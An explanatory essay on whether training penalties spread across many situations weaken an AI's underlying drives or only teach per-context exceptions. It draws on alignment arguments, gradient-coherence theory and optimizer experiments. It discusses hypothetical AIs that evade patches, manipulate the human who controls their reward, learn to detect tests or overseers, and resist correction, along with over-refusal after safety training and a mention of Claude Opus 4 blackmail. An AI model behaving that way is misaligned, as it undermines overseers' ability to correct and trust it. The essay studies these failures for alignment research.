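# Whether Penalizing an AI in Many Different Situations Changes the Drive Behind Its Behavior

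## The patching problem and the reply from diverse training

Developers shape an AI model's behavior partly through penalties, a term that covers any training signal that makes a behavior less likely, such as a negative reward or practice on a better response. People who work on AI safety have long worried that each penalty removes one bad behavior but leaves its cause in place. For example, a model penalized for flattering users about their essays may stop doing that but still flatter them about their business plans. If both kinds of flattery have the same cause, that cause is a drive, which is a disposition inside a model that contributes to its behavior in many different situations and need not involve feelings.

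One reply to the worry relies on variety in training. Suppose developers penalize flattery in many contexts, or types of situation, such as chats, coding tasks and tasks with tools. The model could learn a separate exception, or patch, for each context, which would suppress flattery there but leave the drive as it was. Or it could learn a shared change, which would alter something that affects its behavior in all the penalized contexts at once. Patches may well be easy to learn for two contexts, but the argument is that a shared change is easier to learn for two hundred, and that training tends toward the easier solution.

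### One drug after another

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, described the problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. The nearest unblocked strategy is the option most like the forbidden one among those the prohibition fails to cover.

His example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers give it more computing power, which widens its options, and it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from the score of any outcome in which the AI administers heroin, so it plans to give people cocaine instead. They penalize every drug currently on the schedule of prohibited substances, and the AI considers researching a new one. When they forbid it to administer psychoactive drugs by force,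 it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. After a penalty on persuasion, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage and all seems well. Later, when it is too capable for anyone to edit it against its will, it notices that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

Yudkowsky also puts the story in symbols. The AI ranks its options by a utility function U₁, and its best attainable option, X₁, turns out to be bad. The programmers add a penalty term P₁, so that U₂ = U₁ + P₁, and the new best option looks acceptable. Then the AI gains more options, and the best of them by U₂ is an X₂ that differs from X₁ just enough to avoid the penalty P₁. After n rounds, the function is U₁ + P₁ + … + Pₙ, which still contains the original goal U₁ unchanged.

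He gives three conditions for the problem to recur. First, the AI must choose actions for their consequences, or run some other search that can find a similar X′ meeting the same criterion when X is blocked. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbors of X. Tic-tac-toe is simple enough that a designer who forbids the center square can check that no other square is strategically almost the same. Third, the designers must lack an exact specification of what they value in the domain. The designers of a chess program have one because the rules define a win, so they don't need an endless series of patches to specify which final positions are good.

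Yudkowsky notes that when a law bans a profitable practice, people and firms often similarly move to the closest legal one. Douglas Lenat's computer program Eurisko did something like this in the early 1980s. While designing fleets for a naval wargame, it found that damaged warships could trade places with fuel tenders in the rear. The organizers changed the rule, but by Lenat's account the changes opened more loopholes than they closed, including one that let a damaged ship sink itself to avoid slowing the fleet.

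Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed with most of this in a comment on the entry, but he saw the problem as an argument against building an AI around an explicitly defined goal. He wrote that a system that maximizes X, except for some bad solutions ruled out by an ad hoc penalty, "looks totally doomed", and he expected reasonable people to work on other designs. Yudkowsky replied that the disagreement might be over whether advanced AI systems will maximize anything over a rich space of options. He thought they would, including the designs based on human approval that Christiano favored.

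### What a penalty does to a trained model

Today's language models have no utility function that a programmer can edit. A model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training scores the output with a loss, a number that is higher for worse output. It then computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change as each parameter changes, and moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning is more of this training on a model that has already learned from a large body of text. It makes up much of post-training, which the RLHF Book, a textbook on learning from human feedback, describes as a many-stage process.

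A penalty therefore reaches the model as a change in numbers that also help to compute its answers to other prompts. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, broke this side effect into factors. To a first approximation, one training step on input x with target y changes the log-probabilities of the model's answers to a different input x′ by

Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

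Here η is the step size and G is the correction that the training example calls for. K, the product of the model's gradients on the two inputs, measures how much a parameter change that moves the output on x also moves the output on x′. A depends only on the model's current probabilities for x′. The effect of training on x carries over to x′ when K is large, whether or not anyone intended it, and is negligible when K is near zero. For example, training a network that reads handwritten digits to label an image as a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9, which look similar, but has little effect on dissimilar images.

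The same thing happens with safety training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90 percent of toxic prompts. The training also raised refusals above 20 percent on harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a python process", though no training example had taught the models to refuse those. K between the two kinds of prompt was high from the start and stayed high. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) still describes over-refusal as a frequent result of safety training.

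So a lesson from one set of prompts does reach others, which the reply from diverse training requires at the least. But the refusals spread to prompts that the model represented similarly, rather than following the distinctions the developers cared about. Lu and colleagues reduced this spread by training the models to represent toxic and merely toxic-sounding prompts differently before the refusal training. This is a mixed result for anyone hoping that penalties will generalize, since if a model already distinguishes sharply between two contexts, a penalty in one may not change its behavior in the other.

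In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) worked out where the probability goes when a reward of −1 pushes an answer down. If the model has just produced token y, the update lowers that token's logit (the raw score behind its probability) in proportion to π(y)·(1 − π(y)), where π(y) is its current probability. It raises the logit of every other token v in proportion to π(v)·π(y). For example, if three options have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent and the first is penalized, a step of size one changes their logits by −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06. Their probabilities become about 50, 38 and 11 percent, so the second option gains some 86 percent of what the first lost. Ren and Sutherland describe a more extreme case, called the squeezing effect, in which the penalized answer was already unlikely. The freed probability then goes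 mostly to the most likely remaining answer, and nearly all the others also lose probability.

This resembles the nearest unblocked strategy, but it is learned, and "nearest" means whatever the model was already most inclined to do instead. That can help when the alternatives are good. Penalties alone raised the share of MATH benchmark problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at the first attempt from 63.2 to 75.7 percent, because its other candidate answers were often right. But if a model disposed to flatter is penalized for calling an essay "brilliant", it may call the essay "superb" instead. Zhu and colleagues also point out that the updates stop once the model no longer makes the mistake. This protects what the model already knows in mathematics, but it also means that the pressure on a drive ends when the visible behavior ends, whether or not the drive has changed.

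The arithmetic so far concerns a single input. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends it to other inputs, where a badly placed penalty on one example can also shift the model's confidence in its answers. Nothing in a trained model is protected from penalties the way the original goal was in Yudkowsky's sum, so a penalty on one behavior may weaken the source of that behavior, though it may also leave it unchanged.

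### Broken vases and five premises

In 2017 the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong asked whether an AI could learn from its patches. He imagined a cleaning robot that rushes through its work and knocks over a white vase. Its designers add a patch against breaking white vases. On the next run it breaks a blue one, so they forbid that too, then red vases, mauve-turquoise vases, and black vases with cloisonné enamel. Armstrong suggested treating the patches as examples and having the robot work out what they have in common, which is presumably that it shouldn't break vases. He noted that even the first patch requires some generalization, since it has to cover white vases in every location and every light. He also hoped an AI could generalize much further, inferring a rule against imprisoning small children from prohibitions on quite different things.

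He left open whether designers can supply enough example patches for the AI to work out most of the others they would want, and whether the AI can do so without simply learning to manipulate the human. The vase case makes the second problem look less serious than it is, because the rule the designers want there, "don't break vases," is also simpler than a list of colors. But suppose a person delivers the robot's reward by pressing a button. The rule "reward comes when the person presses the button" is about as simple as a rule can be and fits all the data, and a robot that learned it would have a reason to manipulate the person.

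Scott Alexander gave an early version of the reply for language models in 2022, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. OpenAI had penalized its chatbot for offensive answers to testers' questions, and Alexander wrote that this "isn't just adding in a million special cases", because AIs can generalize from examples. He also presented the opposing case there, in *Nicholas Decker in Hell*. In it, a scholar can punish a man named Nicholas only for the thoughts he hears about. When Nicholas mentions one, the scholar clubs him, then announces that the blows have trained Nicholas not to want that, "so there's no problem".

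Spelled out, the reply needs five things to be true:

1. The bad behaviors share a cause. One drive lies behind the flattery about essays and the flattery about business plans, as opposed to separate habits that look alike from outside.
2. The penalties add up on that cause. Gradients from different contexts must push the relevant parameters the same way often enough to accumulate, a property that researchers measure as gradient coherence.
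3. Changing the cause costs less than learning many exceptions.
4. No other common fix is as cheap. A model might satisfy every penalty with one general rule that leaves the drive intact, for instance by learning to recognize the overseer or the test.
5. Developers can supply the necessary variety, in a training set of a size they could actually build.

Each premise can fail separately. Even if the behaviors share a drive, the penalties may not accumulate on it, and if they do, they may still teach the model to detect when it is being tested. Armstrong's worry about manipulation is a case of the fourth premise failing, and his worry about the number of patches concerns the fifth. The cost in the third premise includes damage to whatever else the drive supports. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) found that training a model on several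 objectives often improves some and degrades others, to an extent that varies considerably between models.

Yudkowsky had an argument against any such reply. "Poisonous" is one word to a human, he wrote, but the set of poisonous molecules has an extremely complicated shape. He thought the same of "low-value", and concluded that examples labeled by humans would be unlikely to specify everything the designers meant. *Patch resistant*, an article on the same difficulty, contrasts mathematics with human values. Mathematics seems to have a central core, so a system that can prove several very hard theorems could probably prove Gödel's as well without special instruction. Human values, on this view, have many independent parts, and getting one right doesn't help with the others.

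The argument is strong against a plan to teach an AI all human values by listing its mistakes. The reply from diverse training needs only the narrower claim that penalties can weaken one drive, such as the drive toward flattery. A single drive might have the sort of core that human values as a whole lack. Whether real drives have such a core is a question about particular models, and the vase example can't settle it because Armstrong chose a case that everyone already has a word for.

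### The test in held-out contexts

Suppose developers penalize flattery in ten contexts and it disappears from all ten. The model may have learned ten separate exceptions, or its underlying drive to flatter may have weakened. Its behavior in those ten contexts would look the same either way, so the main test of the reply is how the model behaves in held-out contexts, which were not part of the training. A model that learned only exceptions should flatter there about as much as before, while a model with a weaker drive should flatter less.

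In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate the underlying point with an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might have ended up preferring smooth arm movements, approving looks from its owner, bright colors, or some mixture, and any of these preferences would get the barn painted (*Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to …?*). In another entry, *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they apply this to current models, arguing that an AI that truly aims to help and one with odder drives that usually coincide with helping will act alike in typical cases, so one has to look at the edge cases. They count blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 among those.

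A good result in a held-out context still needs careful interpretation. The held-out context may be so similar to a training context that an exception learned for one covers both. The training may also have suppressed far more than its target. A model that had stopped praising anything would pass a test for flattery, and a model that refused every prompt would pass a test for harmful answers. Lu and colleagues recorded refusals that are a less extreme version of the second case. Testers therefore also have to check that the model still praises a good essay.

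OpenAI ran a comparison of this kind on a harmless habit, with a reward in place of a penalty. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models began putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose reward signal favored answers with such creatures in 76.2 percent of the datasets the company audited (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. Shared parameters may not be the whole explanation, because developers had also reused some of the models' own outputs as training data, which could have spread the habit further.

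OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. For that model, OpenAI resorted to a patch in its coding program, Codex. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* quotes the patch, a written instruction not to mention "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creature references.

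## How penalties from many situations add up

OpenAI's goblins spread well beyond the one personality whose training had rewarded them, but the reply from diverse training requires more than spread. The second of its five premises is that penalties from many contexts accumulate on the drive behind the behavior faster than training builds up a separate exception for each context. The case for this premise starts with the way training combines its examples.

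At each step, training computes a gradient for every example in a batch and updates the parameters using the average. Suppose a batch has a hundred examples, and each would change one parameter that no other example affects. All hundred would also change one shared parameter, in the same direction and by that same amount. Averaging shrinks each individual change to a hundredth of its size, because the other ninety-nine gradients are zero for that parameter. The shared change keeps its full size, so the shared parameter moves a hundred times as fast.

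In *Coherent Gradients*, Chatterjee (2020) proposed gradient coherence to explain why neural networks large enough to memorize a dataset with random labels still learn patterns from real data that hold for new examples. On this account, the network learns what examples have in common when many of their gradients agree, and fits the examples individually when none do.

### Four examples and one common feature

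Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, illustrate the idea with a model small enough to follow by hand. It predicts a label as a weighted sum of six input features, with all weights starting at zero. The four training examples have labels of 1 or −1. Each has one private feature, which is zero in every other example, while the sixth feature matches the label in all of them. The test example has its own private feature and the same common feature.

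The model could fit the training data with the four private weights alone, and it would then predict zero for the fifth example. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that follows the gradient, finds a different solution. Each example's gradient is equally large on its private feature and on the common one, so the average over the four examples is

r · (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, 0, 1)

where r is the error that remains. The common weight grows four times as fast as any private weight. When the error reaches zero, the common weight stands at 4/5 and the private ones at 1/5, and the model predicts 80 percent of the right value for the test example. Without the common feature, the model fits the four training examples just as well, but its prediction for the fifth never leaves zero.

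Chatterjee and Zielinski measure coherence in real networks by counting how many examples, on average, a training step for one example helps, including the example itself. This number is 1 if the gradients have nothing in common and equals the sample size if they are identical. In the small model it is 2.5, because a step for one example helps that example fully and each of the other three half as much. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs and measured coherence on a sample of 50,000 examples. It rose from about 1 to about 40 in the first few passes through the data, stayed around 20 while the network did most of its learning, and fell back to about 1 at the end. When they replaced the photographs with random pixels, coherence usually stayed below 5.

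Real photographs differ from noise in many ways, so this comparison alone can't show that coherence is the cause. Chatterjee and Zielinski also changed the training procedure. For each parameter, they used the median of the updates from three small batches instead of the average. The median discards an update that comes from only one batch. With half of the photographs replaced by noise, ordinary training learned the real images and the noise about equally well, while the median version learned the real images but not the noise. The gap between training and test accuracy fell from 77 to 26 percentage points. On unaltered ImageNet it fell only from 47 to 43, so either updates specific to individual images contributed less to the gap there or the median removed fewer of them.

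Another experiment concerned why networks learn some images early and others late. When trained on one image at a time, a network needed about 43 steps to learn an early image and 41 to learn a late one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The early images were easy only when the network trained on them alongside other images, because other images pushed it in the same direction. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) reports related experiments that moved a group of examples away from the rest of the data by a fixed distance. The group gained an advantage in training when its members moved in the same direction, but the advantage collapsed when each moved in a random direction. This suggests that a few severe penalties can't replace many penalties that push in the same direction.

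Coherence averaged over a whole network can hide what individual layers are doing. AlexNet, an older image classifier, reached an overall coherence of 40 on random pixels, where there was nothing general to learn. In its first layer, however, coherence was close to 1, and each image pushed the weights in its own direction. High overall coherence during penalty training could also hide a few layers that sort the contexts and store an exception for each. Chatterjee and Zielinski studied only images and plain gradient descent, leaving language and transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, for later work.

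### From a common feature to a drive

The same arithmetic applies to penalties, in an illustration that Chatterjee and Zielinski do not themselves give. Suppose that a model flatters users in N contexts and that the strength of the flattery in context i is

sᵢ = 1 + d + eᵢ

The 1 is the strength of the drive before any penalty, d is the change to the drive, and eᵢ is the exception for context i. Both d and the exceptions start at zero. Training pushes every sᵢ to 0 by minimizing the loss ½(s₁² + … + s_N²).

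An exception affects only its own context, so the gradient for eᵢ is sᵢ. The drive affects all of them, so the gradient for d is s₁ + … + s_N. The contexts start out equal and stay equal, which makes this sum N times the gradient for any one exception. Throughout training, then, d is N times as large as each eᵢ. Training ends when 1 + d + eᵢ = 0, and substituting d = N·eᵢ gives

eᵢ = −1/(N+1) and d = −N/(N+1)

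A new context has no exception, so the flattery there has strength 1 + d = 1/(N+1). Half of the drive remains after penalties in one context, a fifth after four, and a hundredth after ninety-nine. In all three cases, the flattery has disappeared from the training contexts.

The claim that training tends toward the smallest fix has a precise meaning here. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) explains that for linear problems of this kind, gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared parameter changes. That sum would be N if exceptions alone removed the flattery, and 1 if a change to the drive alone removed it. The mixture described above has the smallest sum, N/(N+1), so training always makes part of the correction through exceptions. Whether general solutions also require smaller parameter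 changes in real networks has to be measured.

It also matters whether the penalties are applied one at a time or together. Yudkowsky's programmers added each of theirs after the last had failed. In the illustration, a penalty in the first context leaves half of the drive. A penalty in the second context then has flattery of strength ½ to remove, and it does this equally by weakening the drive and by adding a new exception, so a quarter of the drive remains. After four contexts in a row, only a sixteenth is left, compared with a fifth when training covers all four together. But training in sequence also overcorrects. The first context still has its original exception although the drive is now much weaker, so the model may withhold praise there that a good essay deserves. If developers correct this by training repeatedly on all four contexts, the drive returns to a fifth of its original strength.

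So far the illustration treats an exception as no easier to learn than a change to the drive. Suppose instead that a unit of change in an exception's parameter has a times the effect on behavior, so that sᵢ = 1 + d + a·eᵢ. The factor counts twice, because the gradient for eᵢ is a times as large and each unit that eᵢ moves also does a times as much. The exception therefore does a²/N as much of the work as the drive, and the share of the drive that remains in a new context becomes

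a² / (N + a²)

If a is 10, it takes 900 contexts to bring the remainder down to a tenth.

| Penalized contexts (N) | Drive remaining if a = 1 | Drive remaining if a = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% |
| 4 | 20% | 96% |
| 99 | 1% | 50% |
| 900 | 0.1% | 10% |

The value of *a* is plausibly large when an AI already represents two contexts very differently, since it then has a strong feature on which to base an exception. This fits the work by Lu and colleagues, in which sharper distinctions between prompts reduced the spread of refusals. In this model, more examples from the same contexts would not help, because they strengthen the push on the drive and the push on the exceptions equally. The remainder therefore depends on the number of contexts.

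These numbers are also somewhat encouraging. With a = 10 and 900 contexts, nine tenths of the drive disappears even though coherence is low, with a step for one context helping fewer than 10 of the 900 by Chatterjee and Zielinski's count. Each context pushes strongly on its own parameter and only weakly on the shared one, but the weak pushes from all 900 contexts add up.

### The race between pathways

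The illustration has a single layer of parameters. In deeper networks, the advantage of a common feature can grow during training. Chatterjee and Zielinski showed this by replacing each weight in their small model with the product of two weights, both starting at 0.01. The gradient for each weight in a pair is proportional to the other weight, so a pair grows faster as it gets larger. The common pair's lead over the private pairs grew exponentially, and the error on the test example became negligible.

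With four penalized contexts, the same change reduces the share of the drive that remains from a fifth to about a thousandth. By the time the common pair has grown a hundredfold, from 0.01 to about 1, each private pair has grown only about threefold.

In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) worked out a richer version of this effect in gated deep linear networks, where gates switch whole pathways on or off and everything else is linear. Their networks receive inputs from M domains, such as images or sounds, and produce outputs in M domains, which makes M² possible tasks. A network can fit the training data perfectly with a separate pathway for each task, one pathway shared by all tasks, or something in between.

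The speed of learning depends on how many tasks use a pathway. If P tasks pass through it, the strength B₂ of its middle layer changes according to

τ · dB₂/dt = (P/M²) · B₁² · (S − B₂B₁²D)

where B₁ is the strength of the outer layers, S and D describe the data, and τ sets the time scale. The rate is proportional to P. With ten input and ten output domains, the middle layer of a pathway that serves all 100 tasks learns 100 times as fast as that of a pathway for a single task, if both start at the same strength. The outer layers learn 10 times as fast. Saxe and colleagues describe the result as a race. Once the fastest pathway has removed the error, the others have nothing left to learn from.

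In their simulations, the shared pathway dominated reliably only once training covered about 40 percent of the possible pairs of input and output domains. When training paired each input domain with only a few output domains, the network performed badly on the pairs it had not seen. They found a similar threshold with 10,000 tasks built from handwritten digits and 1,600 built from small photographs, where accuracy on untrained pairs became nearly as high as on trained ones.

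This is the closest theoretical result to what the reply from diverse training predicts, since training on some situations determined the behavior in others. However, the network had already seen every input domain and every output domain of the untrained tasks in other pairs. A model that stops flattering in chats and coding tasks may later be used in a context with no familiar parts. The researchers also set the gates themselves, whereas a language model has to learn its own routes and might learn different ones for different contexts.

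Sharing also required small initial weights, a condition that is harder to meet. Networks with large initial weights still reached zero training error, but they did so by reusing their initial random features, which differed between input domains, and they failed on the untrained pairs. Chatterjee and Zielinski found a similar effect of initial weights in a network where one middle neuron received the common feature and another received only private ones. The common-feature neuron overtook the other even when the other started with 10 or 20 times its weight. When the private-feature neuron's initial advantage was large enough, it stayed ahead and the network generalized poorly.

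This limit weakens the premise itself, because penalties are applied to a language model long after its weights have stopped being small. If pretraining has left strong features for telling contexts apart, exceptions start with an advantage over a shared change. But a pretrained model's features come from data, unlike those of a random network with large weights. If the model already uses a single representation of flattery in both chats and coding tasks, the shared change would start with the advantage instead. The second premise therefore relies on the first, that one drive lies behind the different behaviors.

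### Optimizers and the shared change

The derivation also assumed plain gradient descent, in which a parameter with a gradient N times as large moves N times as far. Developers mostly train language models with other optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into parameter changes). Adam, for years the usual choice, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of how large its recent gradients have been. This can remove the advantage the argument relies on, because a parameter with larger gradients also has its step divided by a larger number.

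Wilson and colleagues proved a result, though not about penalties, that applies to the penalty illustration. If every step uses all the examples and the parameters start at zero, Adam moves the drive and each exception by the same amount. They all end at −½, and half of the drive remains for any number of contexts. If exceptions are also 10 times easier to learn, about 91 percent of the drive remains, again for any number of contexts.

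In one constructed example, only one feature predicted the labels of new data, and each training example also had features unique to it that didn't help classify any other example. Gradient descent classified new data perfectly over a wide range of conditions. AdaGrad, an adaptive optimizer in the same family as Adam, put every new example in the same class. On four practical tasks in image recognition, language modeling and parsing, adaptive optimizers also generalized worse than non-adaptive methods, even when they fit the training data as well or better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such examples as a warning about adaptive methods but does not make a general case against them.

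The figure of one half is unlikely to hold in a real network. It requires the drive to occupy one parameter and each exception another, because Adam rescales each parameter separately. If a drive is spread over millions of parameters that also serve other purposes, agreement between contexts still shapes the gradient before Adam rescales it. Still, the result shows that the number of contexts has no guaranteed effect, and that 1/(N+1) is a poor forecast for a model trained with Adam.

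Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used for its V4 model, raises a similar problem. A layer's gradient is a matrix that can be split into independent directions of different strengths, and Muon makes those strengths equal before taking a step. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) repeated the routing task of Saxe and colleagues with a simplified version of Muon. The network had seven input and seven output domains, and training covered 14 of the 49 possible pairs. Plain stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch at each step, learned a shared solution that also worked for the other 35. Simplified Muon fit the 14 training pairs perfectly but failed on the rest because it had memorized each pair separately.

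Full Muon behaved much the same in a small transformer that learned to count around a circle of eight numbers. Training included steps of 1, 2 and 3 forward and of 1 and 3 backward. A model trained with gradient descent could also count backward by 2, almost as well as forward, but one trained with Muon did this poorly. Changing the order of the data did not remove the problem.

Muon's evenness also has advantages. When Dragutinović and colleagues trained an image classifier on digits that each contained a telltale pixel, gradient descent relied less on the pixel when it was faint, but Muon did better when it was bright. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) also describes a setting where it helps to speed up what gradient descent would learn late. The same might be true when a drive is hard to change but exceptions to it are easy to learn. No one has yet shown this for penalties, and the experiments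 on shared structure suggest the opposite. The choice of optimizer, like the problem of initial weights, weakens the premise because it can determine whether agreement between contexts produces a shared change at all.

### When the pressure runs out

Even under plain gradient descent, the penalties eventually stop changing the drive. In the illustration, every gradient is proportional to the flattery that remains in the training contexts. Once that flattery reaches zero, more training on the same four contexts cannot bring the remainder of the drive below a fifth. The stopping that Zhu and colleagues found useful in mathematics therefore leaves a drive at whatever level it had reached when the behavior disappeared. This limits what a given set of contexts can achieve, but it is consistent with the premise that penalties add up while they last.

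Real contexts will not all improve at the same pace, though, and researchers disagree about what happens as some drop out. Carbonnelle (2022), in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, argues that the intuition about coherence "only holds at the very beginning of training", while the network still gets most examples wrong. After that, a few difficult examples can dominate the gradient. Carbonnelle trained a small network on artificial data in which noise made some examples resemble the opposite class. By about the sixth step, these difficult examples accounted for as much of the loss as all the regular ones together. From then on, individual neurons pushed some groups of regular examples in the wrong direction, against those examples' own gradients.

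Chatterjee and Zielinski agree with part of this. They show that if only a fraction p of the examples still has any gradient, coherence falls to p times its earlier value, and they expect a network to overfit when a few examples dominate the average. Chatterjee had earlier observed such a shift in a network trained on handwritten digits with a quarter or half of the labels shuffled. The correctly labeled digits accounted for most of the progress at first, and the mislabeled ones did a few steps later, once the network had fit the others. But in the ImageNet measurements, each image still helped about 20 in the sample while the loss was falling, which suggests that agreement between examples can last well beyond the first few steps.

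Penalties therefore probably teach different things early and late in training. Suppose a model soon stops flattering in ninety ordinary contexts but continues in ten unusual ones. The early updates come from all hundred contexts and mostly change whatever those contexts share. The later updates come from the remaining ten, and they may mostly create exceptions or even undo some of the earlier change. Carbonnelle's objection thus weakens the premise for the later part of training but not for the early part. Measuring coherence while a language model is trained with penalties would help show how long the early part lasts.

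Training that penalizes a model's own outputs can't penalize behavior the model never produces. For example, a model that flatters only heads of state would probably never do so in training, so the flattery would go unpenalized. Rare behavior also comes under little pressure. By Zhu and colleagues' formula, a penalty pushes down an option of probability π in proportion to π(1 − π). The penalty applies only when the model produces that option, which happens with probability π, so the average push per attempt is proportional to π²(1 − π). For an option with a probability of one in a thousand, that is about 125,000 times weaker than for one with a probability of one half.

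Developers can't directly penalize behavior in situations that are missing from training, so this is where penalties across diverse situations would be most useful. If an AI's flattery of heads of state comes from the same drive as its flattery of students, penalizing its flattery of students weakens both, even if no head of state appears in the training data. Developers can also write a scenario involving a head of state and train the model on a good response to it. But if a drive affects behavior only in situations absent from training, no penalty produces a gradient that would weaken it.

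The largest assumption is that the effects add up as 1 + d + eᵢ. Real networks are not linear, and the parameter change that reduces flattery in a chat may differ from the one that reduces it in a code review. Ren and Sutherland's factor K, the product of the gradients on two inputs, would then be smaller than in the illustration, and it could change during training. Suppose that the parts of the gradients that act on the drive have a cosine of only 0.1 between any two contexts, including a new one (a cosine of 1 means the same direction). If exceptions are as easy to learn as before, penalties in ninety-nine contexts leave 16 percent of the drive's effect in the new context, compared with 1 percent under full overlap. Penalties in four contexts leave 83 percent.

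Penalties that only partly agree still add up, but it takes many more contexts to produce the same change. Penalties with no overlap never accumulate, and if some contexts reward flattery while others penalize it, the effects can cancel. The illustration also includes only one parameter shared by all the contexts, but a cue present in every penalized context would receive the same combined push as the drive.

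## When one general change costs less than many exceptions

Even if penalties from many contexts push on a shared drive, the reply from diverse training still depends on its third premise, that changing the drive costs a model less than learning an exception for every context. Whether this is true depends partly on the meaning of "cost", which has at least three senses. The same change can have a low cost in one sense and a high cost in another.

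### Three senses of cost

The most concrete way to compare one general change with many exceptions is by how much the parameters must change to bring the loss down to a given level. Researchers usually measure the size of this change by its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Plain gradient descent tends toward small changes in linear problems like the flattery illustration. Many developers also use weight decay, which adds a term to the loss that grows with the size of the parameters.

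Cost can also mean length of description. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, explain the standard version, called the two-part code. To transmit a set of answers, a sender first transmits a model and then the information that the model's predictions leave out. The total number of bits is

L(θ) − log₂ Q(answers | questions, θ)

where L(θ) is the length of the code for the model's parameters θ, and Q is the probability that this model gives to the correct answers. A rule such as "don't flatter anyone" keeps the first term small. Two hundred exceptions make it large, and they are worth the bits only if they predict the training data much better.

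The remaining sense is stability, or how much a solution's parameters can be randomly disturbed before the loss rises. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connect stability to description length in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. Specifying a solution takes about 10 bits if one in a thousand possible parameter settings behaves almost exactly like it, and about 20 bits if only one in a million does. A solution that fills more of the parameter space therefore has a shorter description, and its parameters need less precision. In language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, a complexity estimate based on this idea closely tracked how far the models could be compressed before their loss rose.

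Neither quantity measures how far the parameters have to move from their current values. A model might have a broad, stable solution far from its current parameters and a fragile one nearby. Training also doesn't minimize description length directly, and Yang and colleagues note that researchers still debate whether a preference for simplicity explains how large networks generalize. However, their measure of description length correlated with the gap between training and test error in image classifiers at 0.9 or higher.

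### The break-even number

Suppose a general change costs G and each exception costs c. Then N exceptions cost N·c, and the general change is cheaper once

N > G/c

If the general change takes 600 bits to describe and an exception for one context takes 20, the general change takes fewer bits than the exceptions only when there are more than 30 contexts.

Gradient descent doesn't switch abruptly at this point. In the flattery illustration, with the squared size of a change as its cost, G is 1. An exception that is *a* times as effective per unit of change costs c = 1/a², so the break-even number G/c is a². The share of the drive that remained there, a²/(N + a²), is therefore the same as

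(G/c) / (N + G/c)

At the break-even number, then, half of the drive is still there. Bringing it down to a tenth takes nine times as many contexts.

N is the number of exceptions a model would need, which may be far smaller than the number of contexts on the developers' list. One exception for anything involving code could cover forty coding contexts, and if every penalized context shared a cue, N would be one.

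### When memorizing becomes expensive

The idea of a break-even number has a precedent in research on grokking, in which a network first fits its training data but fails on new examples, then gets those right too after much more training. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) studies grokking in small transformers that learned addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. Such a network can memorize the sums in its training data or learn a procedure that works for all sums.

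Varma and colleagues call a mechanism inside the network a circuit, and call it efficient if it produces large logits from a small parameter norm. Weight decay favors efficient circuits. The general procedure already covers any sum that researchers add to the training data, so the norm it needs stays the same, while a memorizing circuit needs a larger norm to store each new sum. At some critical dataset size the two are equally efficient, and above it training should eventually favor the general procedure.

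To check this, they trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorize. The more data these networks had, the larger the norm they needed to produce a logit of a given size. For networks that used the general procedure, the required norm didn't depend on the amount of data.

The theory also predicted a previously unreported effect, that networks that had mastered addition would go back to memorizing if they were trained further on a small enough subset of the same sums. When Varma and colleagues tested this, accuracy on the other sums fell from near perfect to near zero below a certain subset size, even though nothing in the new training contradicted the general procedure. If penalties work similarly, a drive weakened by training in hundreds of contexts could regain strength when later training covers only a few of them.

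However, each sum needs its own entry in memory, while thousands of penalized chats might share one exception, so the number of contexts is again what matters for penalties. The explanation also relies on weight decay, and grokking sometimes occurs without it. Varma and colleagues add that the explanation assumes a sharp divide between memorizing and general circuits. Realistic tasks probably have many circuits in between, such as one that makes an exception for everything that involves code.

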